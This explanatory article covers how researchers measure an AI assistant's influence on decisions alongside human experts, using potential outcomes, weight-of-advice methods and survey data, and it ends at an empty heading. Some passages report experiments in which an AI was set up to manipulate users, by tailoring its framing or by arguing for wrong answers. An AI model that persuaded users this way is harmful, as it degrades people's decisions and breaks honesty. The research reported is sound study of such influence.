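# Measuring an AI assistant's marginal influence when users also hear from human experts

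## What is an assistant's marginal influence on a decision?

The marginal influence of one source of advice is the difference between the decision a person makes with it and the decision they would have made without it, given the other sources available. Suppose a patient with a severe headache asks an AI chatbot whether to have an immediate scan, and then asks a doctor. Both urge the scan, and the patient has it. The chatbot may have made the difference, but the doctor's advice might have been enough, or the patient might have insisted on a scan whatever anyone said. Nobody can tell which is true from the chat log, because the conversations and the decision could be the same in all three cases.

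An *assistant* is a conversational AI system that a person consults before deciding, like the chatbot here. An *expert* is a human professional the same person also hears from, like the doctor, and *adviser* covers both. A health service considering offering an assistant to patients who already have doctors needs to know the assistant's marginal influence. A court needs a similar measure when a family blames a chatbot for a harm that also had other causes.

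### How many people ask both

The best figures come from health. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 80% had sought health information or advice from a health professional in the past year, and 32% from an AI tool or chatbot. Other surveys give lower and higher figures for AI, at least partly because they ask different things. When Gallup asked people which sources they turn to, 73% named doctors or other professionals at a practice they regularly visit, and 16% named AI (*Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*, November 2025). In Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, based on a survey in October 2025, 85% got health information from providers at least sometimes and 22% from chatbots. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for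 Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked adults in June 2026 about eight specific health purposes, and 34% said they used chatbots for at least one. Use is also growing, with a later poll by KFF (2026) putting monthly use of AI for health information at 29% in May 2026, up from 17% two years before.

Fewer surveys report how many people consult both an AI assistant and a human expert. In the KFF poll from early 2026, 29% of adults had used AI for advice about their physical health, and 58% of those said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, which is about 17% of all adults. This is a rough estimate because a patient who follows up with a doctor may not ask the same question again, and it leaves out people who see the doctor first. Many people seem to do that, since Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of adults use chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from a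 doctor. In Britain, a July 2026 YouGov survey asked only where people turn first for health information, and 17% said a healthcare professional while 8% said a standalone AI tool.

### Potential outcomes and randomization

Counting who asks whom doesn't show what the asking changed. Statisticians define this kind of change using *potential outcomes*, which are what would happen to one person under each course of action. Hernán and Robins (2020) illustrate the idea with two heart patients in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook. Zeus receives a transplant and dies within five days, but would have lived without it. Hera receives one and lives, as she would have without it. The transplant had an effect on Zeus's survival because his two potential outcomes differ, and none on Hera's because hers are the same. Hernán and Robins specify both outcomes for each patient in their example. For a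 real patient we can observe only one, so we generally cannot compute an individual effect from data.

A patient with two possible advisers has four potential outcomes instead of two. Y(a, e) is the patient's choice, with 1 for having the scan and 0 for not having it. The value of a is 1 if the assistant urges the scan and 0 if the patient does not consult it, and e is defined the same way for the expert. Then Y(0,0) is what the patient would do after hearing from neither, Y(1,0) after the assistant alone, Y(0,1) after the expert alone and Y(1,1) after both. For a patient who would see the expert either way, the assistant's marginal influence is Y(1,1) minus Y(0,1). If the patient has heard from both, only Y(1,1) can be observed.

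Average influence is easier to estimate. A researcher can randomly assign patients to hear from the assistant, the human expert, both or neither. If the four groups are large enough, they will closely resemble each other, so differences in the share who have the scan estimate the average effect of the advice. Without random assignment, the groups may differ from the start. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health but only 17% of those aged 65 and over, so simply comparing users with non-users would partly compare the young with the old.

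### The scan example

Suppose, then, that researchers run such an experiment with patients like the one above. The numbers are invented. Whenever an adviser takes part, that adviser urges the scan, and these are the shares of patients who go on to have it:

| | Without the expert | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the assistant** | 10% | 50% |
| **With the assistant** | 40% | 60% |

The assistant raises the share from 10% to 40% among patients who do not hear from the doctor, an effect of 30 points, and from 50% to 60% among patients who do, an effect of 10 points. The *interaction* is the amount by which one adviser's effect changes when the patient also hears from another, so here it is 10 − 30 = −20 points. The doctor's effect is 40 points without the assistant and 20 with it, which gives the same interaction. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) give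 the general formula as the share with both advisers, minus the share with each one alone, plus the share with neither, which here is 60 − 40 − 50 + 10 = −20. They call a negative result "sub-additive" because the two advisers together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

A hundred patients could produce this table in the following way. Ten would have the scan without any advice, and forty would refuse it whatever they heard. Of the remaining fifty, ten would follow only the assistant, twenty would follow only the doctor, and twenty would follow either one. Once the doctor has recommended the scan, those last twenty are already having it, so the assistant can persuade only ten more people. The interaction comes entirely from the twenty who would follow either adviser.

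A different group of a hundred patients could produce the same four percentages. Suppose thirty would follow either adviser, ten would follow only the doctor, and ten would need to hear the advice from both. Nobody in this second group would follow the assistant but not the doctor, and the ten patients the assistant adds are people who wanted a second opinion. Even perfect data on the four shares would not show which group the researchers had studied.

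Interaction also depends on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. In percentage points, the two together raise the risk by about 3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. In ratios, their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects. Smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, which would give a factor of about 52 if the effects multiplied, but the actual factor is 41. The two scales agree in the scan example, where the assistant alone multiplies scans by four, the doctor alone by five, and the two together by only six. Percentage points are still the better scale for most practical purposes because they translate directly into numbers of people. Giving the assistant to a hundred patients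 without a doctor yields thirty extra scans, and giving it to a hundred patients who have one yields ten.

An experiment that varies two things at once in this way is a *factorial* experiment. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, express its results as causal effects, with a main effect for each factor plus the interactions. A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the other factor. The assistant's main effect would be 20 points, halfway between 30 and 10, which is wrong both for patients with a doctor and for those without one. Anyone who quotes it has to say what mix of patients it describes.

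### Four different questions

"How much influence does the assistant have?" can mean at least four things, and the answers differ in size and sometimes in sign.

An assistant's marginal influence can mean how much it sways people compared with an expert. Measuring this requires comparing patients who hear only from the assistant with patients who hear only from the doctor. The shares are 40% and 50%, so the assistant is less persuasive by 10 percentage points. This comparison is the natural one if the assistant is going to replace the doctor.

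If the patient will see the doctor anyway, the useful question is what the assistant adds to the expert's advice. Now the comparison is 60% with 50%, and the answer is plus 10. The contest is a poor guide to this. Imagine a better assistant that persuades exactly as many patients as the doctor does, 50% on its own, but persuades the very same patients. It would draw the contest and add nothing. A feebler assistant that reached people whom doctors fail to reach could add a good deal. (How to divide the 50 points that the two advisers achieve together is a further problem, since their separate effects of 30 and 40 come to 70.)

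Both of these comparisons hold the doctor's part fixed, but in practice the assistant can change it. The *total effect* is the whole effect of access to the assistant, including any change in whether the patient consults the expert or in what the expert says. Two surveys suggest that such changes are common enough to matter. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,660 US adults conducted with Gallup. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 84% still saw a provider, but 14% said that because of what the AI told them, they had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. In a British survey of 2,093 adults by King's Health Partners (2026) and two academic partners, 21% of those who had sought health advice from AI said they had decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot said. These answers deserve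 some caution because respondents are guessing at a potential outcome, which is what they would have done without the AI.

In the scan example, if every patient sees the doctor when there is no assistant, 50% have the scan. If all of them are then given the assistant, 14% might skip the doctor as a result. Assuming those who skip respond to advice as the others do, the scan rate is 60% among the 86% who still see the doctor and 40% among the 14% who don't, which makes 57.2% overall. The total effect is about 7 points instead of 10. If more than half of the patients skipped the doctor, access to the assistant would reduce the number of scans, even though it urges the scan on every patient it talks to and hearing from it puts nobody off.

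The assistant may also leave patients better prepared, or more worried, when they see the doctor. In the West Health survey, 46% of recent users said AI had made them more confident in talking with a provider or asking questions. Different questions may well lead the doctor to give different advice, and the total effect includes that change.

Finally, someone may want to know whether the assistant caused one particular decision, as in most lawsuits and in the case of the patient at the start. The table does not directly show this, because it holds averages. If a patient heard from both advisers and had the scan, we cannot tell from the averages whether that patient would have had it without the assistant.

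### Changing a choice and improving it

The results so far show how many patients have the scan, but not how many should have it. When patients hear from the assistant as well as the doctor, ten more per hundred have the scan. If all ten needed it, the share of patients who make the right decision rises by 10 percentage points. If none did, it falls by 10. If five did, the share stays the same, even though the assistant has changed ten decisions.

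An assistant can also improve decisions without changing how many people choose each option. Suppose that, among 100 patients, an assistant with sounder judgment persuades ten who need the scan to have it and ten who don't need it to decline. The share who have the scan stays at 50%, but the share of right decisions rises by 20 points. A study that counted only scans would find no influence. To measure an effect on the quality of decisions, researchers need a standard for the right choice that does not come from either adviser.

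Sometimes no such standard exists. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, chosen from real market data so that several rankings were defensible. Each participant then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the stocks again. For a random half of the participants, the AI tailored the framing of its arguments to their demographic details and values, but kept the recommendation and evidence the same. In that half, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and rankings moved further toward the AI's. Since the AI's ranking was no more correct than the alternatives, this influence can't be counted as an improvement. The 24-point gap measures only the effect of tailoring. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so the gap doesn't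 show what people would have done without one.

The tailoring had no detectable effect on how participants rated the AI's correctness, trustworthiness or response quality, although they reported feeling more influenced. This is a reason not to treat users' approval as a measure of either kind of effect. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of people who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure is compatible with an assistant that improves many decisions, worsens many, or changes hardly any.

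## How is the influence of a single adviser measured?

People's ratings of an assistant are a poor guide to its influence, so psychologists usually ask people for an answer before and after the advice and measure how far it moved. The standard experiment is the *judge-advisor system*, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" makes the decision, and an "advisor" is anyone who offers an opinion on it.

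### From first estimate to final estimate

A participant first estimates some quantity alone, such as the distance between two cities or the calories in a bowl of rice. The researchers then show the participant an adviser's estimate of the same quantity. This estimate may come from an earlier participant, an expert or an algorithm, and sometimes the researchers make it up. Finally, the participant gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. Most experiments repeat this over many questions, and some pay participants for accuracy.

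The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a patient expects to be off work for 100 days after an operation. An adviser says 200 days, and the patient settles on 140. The patient has moved 40 days out of a possible 100, so the weight given to the advice is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the patient ignored the advice, 0.5 means they settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means they adopted the advice outright. Because the weight is a fraction, researchers can average it over questions with different units, such as days, calories and kilometres.

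Nobody can observe the same person both with and without advice, as the previous section explained, so the formula assumes that the patient would have stuck to 100 days without advice. But patients may revise their guess just by thinking again for a minute. If this patient would have moved to 110 days unaided, the advice changed the estimate by 30 days, but the formula gives 40. Researchers can check for this by having a control group answer twice with no advice in between.

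### Do people give advice too little weight?

Bailey and colleagues (2023) pooled 129 data sets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants in all, and found an average weight of 0.39. They also found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower.

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. If the participant's and adviser's errors are independent, with variances P and A, and neither person tends to guess too high or too low, then a final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w has an error variance of (1 − w)²P + w²A. This is smallest when w = P / (P + A). For two equally accurate people, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging cancels some of their errors. If the participant's error variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight is 0.75.

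A layperson who consults a specialist should usually move well over halfway toward the specialist's opinion, but on average people don't. In the meta-analysis, people gave advice an average weight of 0.48 when researchers described the adviser as good and 0.32 when they described the adviser as poor. The actual accuracy of the advice did not independently predict its weight. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) had already found that people tend to weigh their own opinion above the adviser's.

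Psychologists have offered several explanations. People know the reasons for their own opinion and usually can't see the adviser's. They may also anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, or overrate their own ability. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the first explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. Each then saw a reminder of their own answer beside "another participant's" answer, and could revise. On one question the researchers switched the two, so that the supposed advice was the person's own earlier answer and the supposed reminder was an arbitrary number. About three quarters of participants did not report noticing the switch.

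These participants leaned toward the number labelled as their own, even though the "advice" was the answer they had actually worked out. If people favour their own opinions because they can recall good grounds for them, the participants should have leaned toward the advice. The same bias appeared in three more experiments. One of these tested time pressure and found that it did not reduce the bias, which counts against the idea that people hold on to an answer by inventing reasons for it. Anchoring does not explain the bias well either, because it usually wears off quickly, while people still favour their first estimate after doing other tasks in between. Inflated views of one's own ability don't fully explain it, since an earlier study by Soll and Mannes found that the bias remained after allowing for them.

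Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are wary of others' claims by default because others' interests differ from their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this wariness. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but support it mostly by providing evidence against the alternatives. If the explanation is right, weights from these experiments may be a poor guide to conversational assistants, because the adviser in a typical experiment gives only a number, while an assistant can give as many arguments as the user will read.

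### Where the formula breaks down

When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Trouche and colleagues dropped these cases, 2% of their trials. This is reasonable for computing an average, but it excludes every case in which the adviser agreed with the first estimate, and agreement can have an effect.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) studied near-agreement in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In the first of six experiments, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. A computer program then generated advice that was between 5% and 75% above or below each student's estimate. When the advice was closest, students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time, so its weight was low, but close advice also raised their confidence the most. The weight peaked when the gap between advice and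 estimate was moderate, then slowly fell as the gap grew, although students changed their estimates by more kilometres when the gap was larger. A second experiment, on the calories in food, found much the same pattern.

A patient who is inclined to have a scan but keeps putting it off may book one because an adviser agrees. The adviser has changed the decision, but the weight of advice is either zero or undefined.

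Even when the formula gives a weight, a small change in the final answer can shift it a lot if the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose a patient first estimates 100 days and the advice is 102. A final answer of 105, which the patient may have chosen only because it is a rounder number, has a weight of 2.5, and a final answer of 99 has a weight of −0.5. If the advice were 200 days, the same two answers would have weights of 0.05 and −0.01.

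Researchers must then decide how to handle weights below 0 or above 1. For example, five patients might each start at 100 days and hear advice of 200. Two stay at 100, one moves to 140, one moves to 200, and one distrusts the adviser and drops to 60. Their weights are 0, 0, 0.4, 1 and −0.4, which average 0.20. Schultze and colleagues followed a common practice and raised negative weights to 0, which would make the average 0.28. Trouche and colleagues excluded answers outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, which would make it 0.35.

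In real data the damage is usually smaller, because such answers made up only about 3% of cases in the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, and Schultze and colleagues put the usual figure below 5%. Raising negative weights to 0 still biases the average upward, though. If a group ignores the advice, but half its members happen to drift a tenth of the way toward it and the other half drift the same distance away, the true average weight is 0, but truncation raises it to 0.05. Truncation also hides anyone the advice puts off, and a health service would want to know about those patients.

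Much real advice contains no number, so the change in a person's estimate can't be divided by the initial distance between that estimate and the advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 US residents judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants stated a probability, saw an AI recommendation that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and stated a probability again. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, beliefs moved toward the recommendation by 7 percentage points on average. The shift was largest among people who firmly held the opposite view, while those who already agreed hardly moved.

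Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who is already 95% sure can only rise by five points. But Kovach and colleagues estimate that the average response to an "over 21" recommendation had already fallen to zero among people who were 62% sure, even though they could have risen by 38 points. This is somewhat at odds with the gains in confidence that Schultze and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Schultze and colleagues used a seven-point rating, while Kovach and colleagues used a probability that could affect participants' pay, so it isn't safe to assume that an adviser's agreement always reassures people or never does. In either case, an average weight from one group won't carry over to another group that starts with different opinions.

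### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way to the advice, or that 60% of people ignore it and 40% adopt it completely. Actual data usually mix these patterns, with one cluster of weights at 0, another at 1 and the rest in between.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a two-stage model in which a person first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only people who compromise reach the second stage, where they decide how far to move. The model estimates the probability of each first-stage choice separately from the size of the compromise, so a researcher can see which of these change when the adviser changes. When Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to the experiments on distance, they found that very close advice had low weight because people declined it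 at the first stage.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal between studies and between participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A single average weight therefore poorly summarizes how people in general take advice.

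The mix affects how much the advice improves accuracy. Suppose that participant and adviser are equally accurate, with independent errors. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.39, the error variance is 0.61² + 0.39², or about 0.52 of what it would be without advice, which is close to the 0.50 that equal weighting would give. If instead 39% adopt the advice fully and 61% ignore it, the average weight is still 0.39, but each final answer is one person's unaided estimate, so the error variance doesn't fall at all. A finding that people underweight advice on average therefore doesn't show how much of its benefit they lose.

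Two groups can give advice the same average weight and still make different decisions. Suppose patients arrange for a replacement at work if they expect to be away for more than 150 days. They all initially expect 100 days, and an adviser tells them 200. If every patient moves 40% of the way toward the advice, they all end at 140 days and nobody arranges a replacement. If 40% of patients adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it, 40% arrange a replacement. The average weight is 40% in both cases, but the adviser increases the share of patients who arrange a replacement by 40 percentage points in the second case and has no effect on it in the first.

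### Does asking for a first estimate change the result?

People outside a laboratory seldom write down an answer before they ask for advice. Participants in the judge-advisor system do, and this might commit them to their first answer. If so, the method partly creates the underweighting of advice that it measures.

In the first study in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. One group gave a first estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The other group saw six people's estimates without learning what the food was, so they could not form an opinion of their own. The first group kept their original answer 52.5% of the time. The second group weighed the six estimates more evenly and were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76, but they were less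 confident.

The second study removed the request for a first estimate. Students who knew the food still did worse (average errors of 76 calories against 66, almost identical to before), and their answers were again further from the simple average of the advice. Being able to form an opinion seems to be enough to produce the bias. This is reassuring about the method of asking for a first estimate, although the two studies ran separately and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did not randomly assign people to state one or not. The result also suggests that advice may carry more weight with someone who asks before having any view, as many people who consult an assistant presumably do.

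Earlier advice can also influence a person's first estimate. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that people who receive advice make better first estimates on later questions. Weight of advice is calculated from that improved estimate, so it leaves out what the person has already learned from the adviser. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may hardly change an answer after consulting it, because its earlier advice has already shaped the answer.

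Random assignment avoids most of these problems, because researchers can compare the groups' final answers without asking anyone for a first estimate. They can't see how each person's answer changed, but the method works for choices as well as numbers.

### Human and AI labels

A person's response to an assistant depends both on what it recommends and on knowing that the recommendation comes from an AI. To separate these effects, researchers give everyone the same advice and change only the label. For example, everyone might see an estimate of 200 days off work, with a random half told that it came from a surgeon and the other half told that it came from an AI. Any difference between the groups' average answers is an effect of the label.

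The best-known early results appear to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference. They gave people the same numerical advice under different labels, and people gave it more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than other people.

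The two results can both be true because the experiments tested different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster after seeing the algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues let people blend the advice with their own view without seeing such mistakes first. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data with their two-stage model and traced the preference for algorithms to the first stage. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright than a person's, but those who compromised did not move further toward the advice when it came from an algorithm.

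Recent label experiments use conversational AI instead of forecasting formulas, and many measure people's opinions of the advice rather than their decisions. *People trust human nurses more than AI*, an article on the science news site PsyPost, describes an experiment in which 1,502 US adults read fictional conversations with someone seeking health advice. The participants trusted human nurses more than AI, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than who gave it.

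Studies of financial advice have found similar results. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated the overall quality of AI advice almost half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. Changing the label on an expert's advice made comparatively little difference. A second experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), varied the writing style and the label separately while keeping the facts and the recommendation constant. The style mainly affected what people thought of the message, while the label mainly affected how knowledgeable they thought the source was. An exploratory analysis found no detectable sign that the label's effect depended on the style, but it could have missed a weak dependence.

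These ratings don't show whether anybody would have invested differently. In a 2023 paper, Himmelstein and Budescu found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. At the symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis, another talk reported appreciation and no aversion, both for algorithmic advice and for advice that combined a human with an algorithm. Which label people prefer depends on the task, on whether they have seen the adviser fail, and on whether the researchers ask for a rating or a decision.

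### Advisers that are consistently wrong

Labels matter less if people can learn from experience which advisers deserve attention. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their largest experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then received advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer for some students and always for the wrong answer for the others. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued that the student was wrong.

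When there are only two possible answers, students can't move partway toward the AI's advice, so Jones and colleagues counted how many switched to its answer. They also estimated how many would have switched by chance, assuming that someone who is completely unsure would switch half the time and someone who is certain never would. Students were on average 95% confident about the fifth question, which put the chance rate at about 3%. In an earlier experiment, students were unsure about the last question, and the chance rate was about 40%. In that experiment, 61% switched to the AI's answer even though it had been wrong four times, but attributing all 61% to the AI would greatly overstate its influence.

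These are the shares of students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question after a conversation with the AI:

| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the right answer each time** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not learn the right answer** | 38% | 48% |

Students who found out after each conversation whether they had been right relied much less on the AI with the bad record. Students who got no such feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The students without feedback could still judge the quality of arguments somewhat. On the first four questions, the AI persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who resisted some bad arguments did not learn to distrust later ones.

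People rarely get feedback within minutes in medicine, law or investing, so the bottom row is probably closer to ordinary use. However, the participants were students answering puzzles with little at stake. The researchers had also instructed the AI, OpenAI's now-retired GPT-4.5, to persuade them, whereas an ordinary assistant doesn't usually set out to defend a false answer.

The experiment also shows how much a label experiment can miss. Some students saw only a one-line message, labelled as coming from "The LLM Assistant", that stated which answer was correct. It persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Both groups got the same recommendation from the same kind of source, and the arguments more than doubled the effect. (In a further experiment an AI persuaded people more often than human advisers did, but because the researchers did not tell participants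 which they were talking to, it did not test labels.)

### Why a label effect isn't what an assistant adds

Suppose a label experiment finds that patients who start at 100 days move to 150 when a surgeon says 200, and to 140 when an AI says 200. The weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so labeling the advice as AI reduces its influence by 10 days. A patient who will see the surgeon anyway will settle on 150 days. The experiment doesn't measure how also asking an assistant would affect that number.

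If the assistant also says 200 days, the patient may treat that as repetition and stay at 150, so the assistant has no effect. The patient may instead take it as confirmation and move to 180, an effect of 30 days. Or the assistant may say 120 days and bring the patient down to 140, an effect of −10 days. All three outcomes are compatible with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, so a label effect has the same limitation as the contest between assistant and doctor in the scan example.

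A label experiment has no group that hears from both advisers, so it cannot measure the interaction between them. The additive result in *Trustworthy FinAInce* concerns the style and label of a single message, so it doesn't show how two advisers interact. Adding a label for a combined source doesn't solve the problem either. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compares advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two, but a participant who receives one joint recommendation still hears from only one adviser.

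Holding the advice fixed also removes the most obvious way an assistant could be useful, which is by telling the patient something the surgeon did not, such as a possible complication. The larger literature on weight of advice offers little help, because fewer than 6% of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled looked at the effect of receiving more than one piece of advice. Measuring what the assistant adds requires experiments in which people hear from both advisers and the two sometimes disagree.

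## How do people combine an assistant's advice with an expert's?

When someone hears from two advisers, researchers usually treat the final estimate as a weighted average of the person's first estimate, the assistant's advice and the expert's advice, with weights that add up to 1. They use separate weights because a single fraction can't describe how far the person moved in response to two sources of advice.

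Suppose a patient first expects to be off work for 100 days. An assistant says 200, a surgeon says 160, and the patient settles on 150. Weights of 0.5 on the assistant and 0 on the surgeon would explain this, since the patient has moved halfway to 200. But weights of 0.2 and 0.5 also give 150, adding 20 days for the assistant and 30 for the surgeon. So do weights of 0 and about 0.83. One decision can't show whether the patient ignored the surgeon, ignored the assistant or listened to both.

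### Separating the two weights

A second question can settle it. Suppose the patient asks about a different operation, again starts at 100 days, and now hears 120 from the assistant and 180 from the surgeon. Weights of 0.5 and 0 would lead to a final answer of 110, while weights of 0.2 and 0.5 would lead to 144. Real people don't apply exactly the same weights every time, so researchers ask many questions and use regression to find the weights that come closest to all the final answers:

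final − first = assistant's weight × (assistant − first) + expert's weight × (expert − first) + error

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend a mixed-effects regression that estimates the average weight for each source and how much individuals differ from it. Regression also avoids the extreme values that the weight of advice can take when the advice is close to the person's first estimate.

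The method works only if the advisers disagree. If the assistant and the surgeon always give the same number, the two gaps in the equation are always equal, and we can estimate only the sum of the weights. A sum of 0.7 could mean that the patient follows only the assistant, only the surgeon, or some mixture, and more questions of this kind would not help us determine which. The same problem arises if they disagree but the surgeon's gap is always the same fraction of the assistant's. In the first example the surgeon's gap was 60% of the assistant's, so a new question where the assistant says 300 and the surgeon 220 would not help separate the weights.

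This is a practical problem, because an assistant and a doctor who follow the same medical guidelines will agree on most routine questions. Experimenters can avoid it by making up the advice, but then they may be studying disagreements that real advisers rarely have.

### Consulting an AI and trusting it

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, offer a model of where the weights come from. A person starts with a belief about some quantity and treats each adviser's number as a noisy measurement of it. They then combine the numbers by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the sources they think are more precise. Let *e* be the precision they attribute to the expert, relative to their own first estimate, and let *a* be the same for the assistant. A value of 1 means they trust the adviser exactly as much as themselves. Their decisions are then:

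with the expert alone: (first + *e* × expert) / (1 + *e*)

with both: (first + *e* × expert + *a* × assistant) / (1 + *e* + *a*)

The model separates the probability that a person consults the AI from how much its advice influences them when they do. A survey showing that more people use chatbots is evidence about that probability, but the chatbots could still have little effect on each user.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the assistant's marginal influence. It equals the assistant's weight, *a* / (1 + *e* + *a*), multiplied by the distance between the assistant's advice and the decision the person would have reached with the expert alone. The distance is measured from that decision, rather than from the person's first estimate, because the expert would have changed the estimate even without the assistant.

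Liu and Sinchaisri estimated the weights in an online game that 69 participants played as a university course assignment. Each participant acted as a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. Participants made a first forecast, saw numerical advice, and then gave a final forecast. The advice was labeled as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. In rounds that showed both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.35 on the participant's own forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI.

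Suppose the patient treats the surgeon like the enterprise AI and the assistant like the personal AI. The final answer is then about 150 days, as in the example. Without the assistant, its weight would pass to the patient's first estimate and the surgeon's advice, and the patient would settle on 131, so the assistant's marginal influence is 19 days. That is less than the 28 days you get by multiplying its weight of 0.28 by the 100 days between its advice and the first estimate. If the assistant had said 110, it would have lowered the patient's answer from 131 to 125, even though 110 is higher than the patient's first estimate.

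These figures depend on the model being right about what happens when one adviser is missing. The model implies the enterprise AI would have a weight of 0.51 on its own. In rounds where it was the only adviser, the fitted weight was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with the model but too imprecise to support it much. If 0.65 is correct, the patient would have reached 139 days with the surgeon alone, and the assistant would add 11 days instead of 19. To establish marginal influence, a researcher needs to know what people do with the expert alone, even if the weights from people who heard both advisers are exact.

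### Two ways to rank the same advisers

Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the single-adviser weights in two ways, and the results disagree about which adviser people followed most:

| | Enterprise AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression weight, all rounds pooled** | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Average weight of advice** | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first by one measure and last by the other because regression counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice, while the average counts rounds about equally. For example, a participant might move 1 unit toward advice that is 10 units away in one round, and 70 units toward advice that is 100 units away in another. The average weight is 0.4, but the regression weight is 0.69 because regression counts the second round a hundred times as much as the first.

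The regression weight therefore mostly reflects what people do with advice that is far from their own view, while the average weight is closer to what they do in a typical round. Neither ranking is reliable here, because the intervals around the regression weights overlap heavily and the differences between the average weights could easily be due to chance. Each adviser also appeared with different forecasting tasks, always in the same order, so the tasks may have caused some of the differences.

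No round of the experiment paired an AI with the human expert, which is a larger limitation for understanding how people combine their advice. The weights of 0.37 and 0.28 are both for AIs. All the advice was scripted, and participants never consulted a live assistant or a real professional.

### Who consults the assistant

In ten later rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed in a code before time ran out. They got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and a ten-second limit, and in 20% of rounds with a ten-character code and an eight-second limit. In the hardest rounds, participants tried to get the advice 58 times and succeeded 27 times, so it would have been a mistake to assume that those who didn't see the advice didn't want it.

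Some participants were also more likely than others to consult the AI. If everyone had been equally likely to consult it in each of the two four-character rounds, about 34 of the 69 participants would have done so exactly once. Only 12 did, while 28 never consulted it and 29 did so both times. If half of all patients consult an assistant that adds 19 days to their estimate, making it available raises the average estimate by about 10 days, but half the patients move by 19 days and the rest don't move at all. This calculation also assumes that people who choose to consult an assistant respond to it as everyone else would. We can't confirm that from the game's weights, because they come from rounds that showed the advice to every participant.

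### When the expert expects the patient to ask an AI

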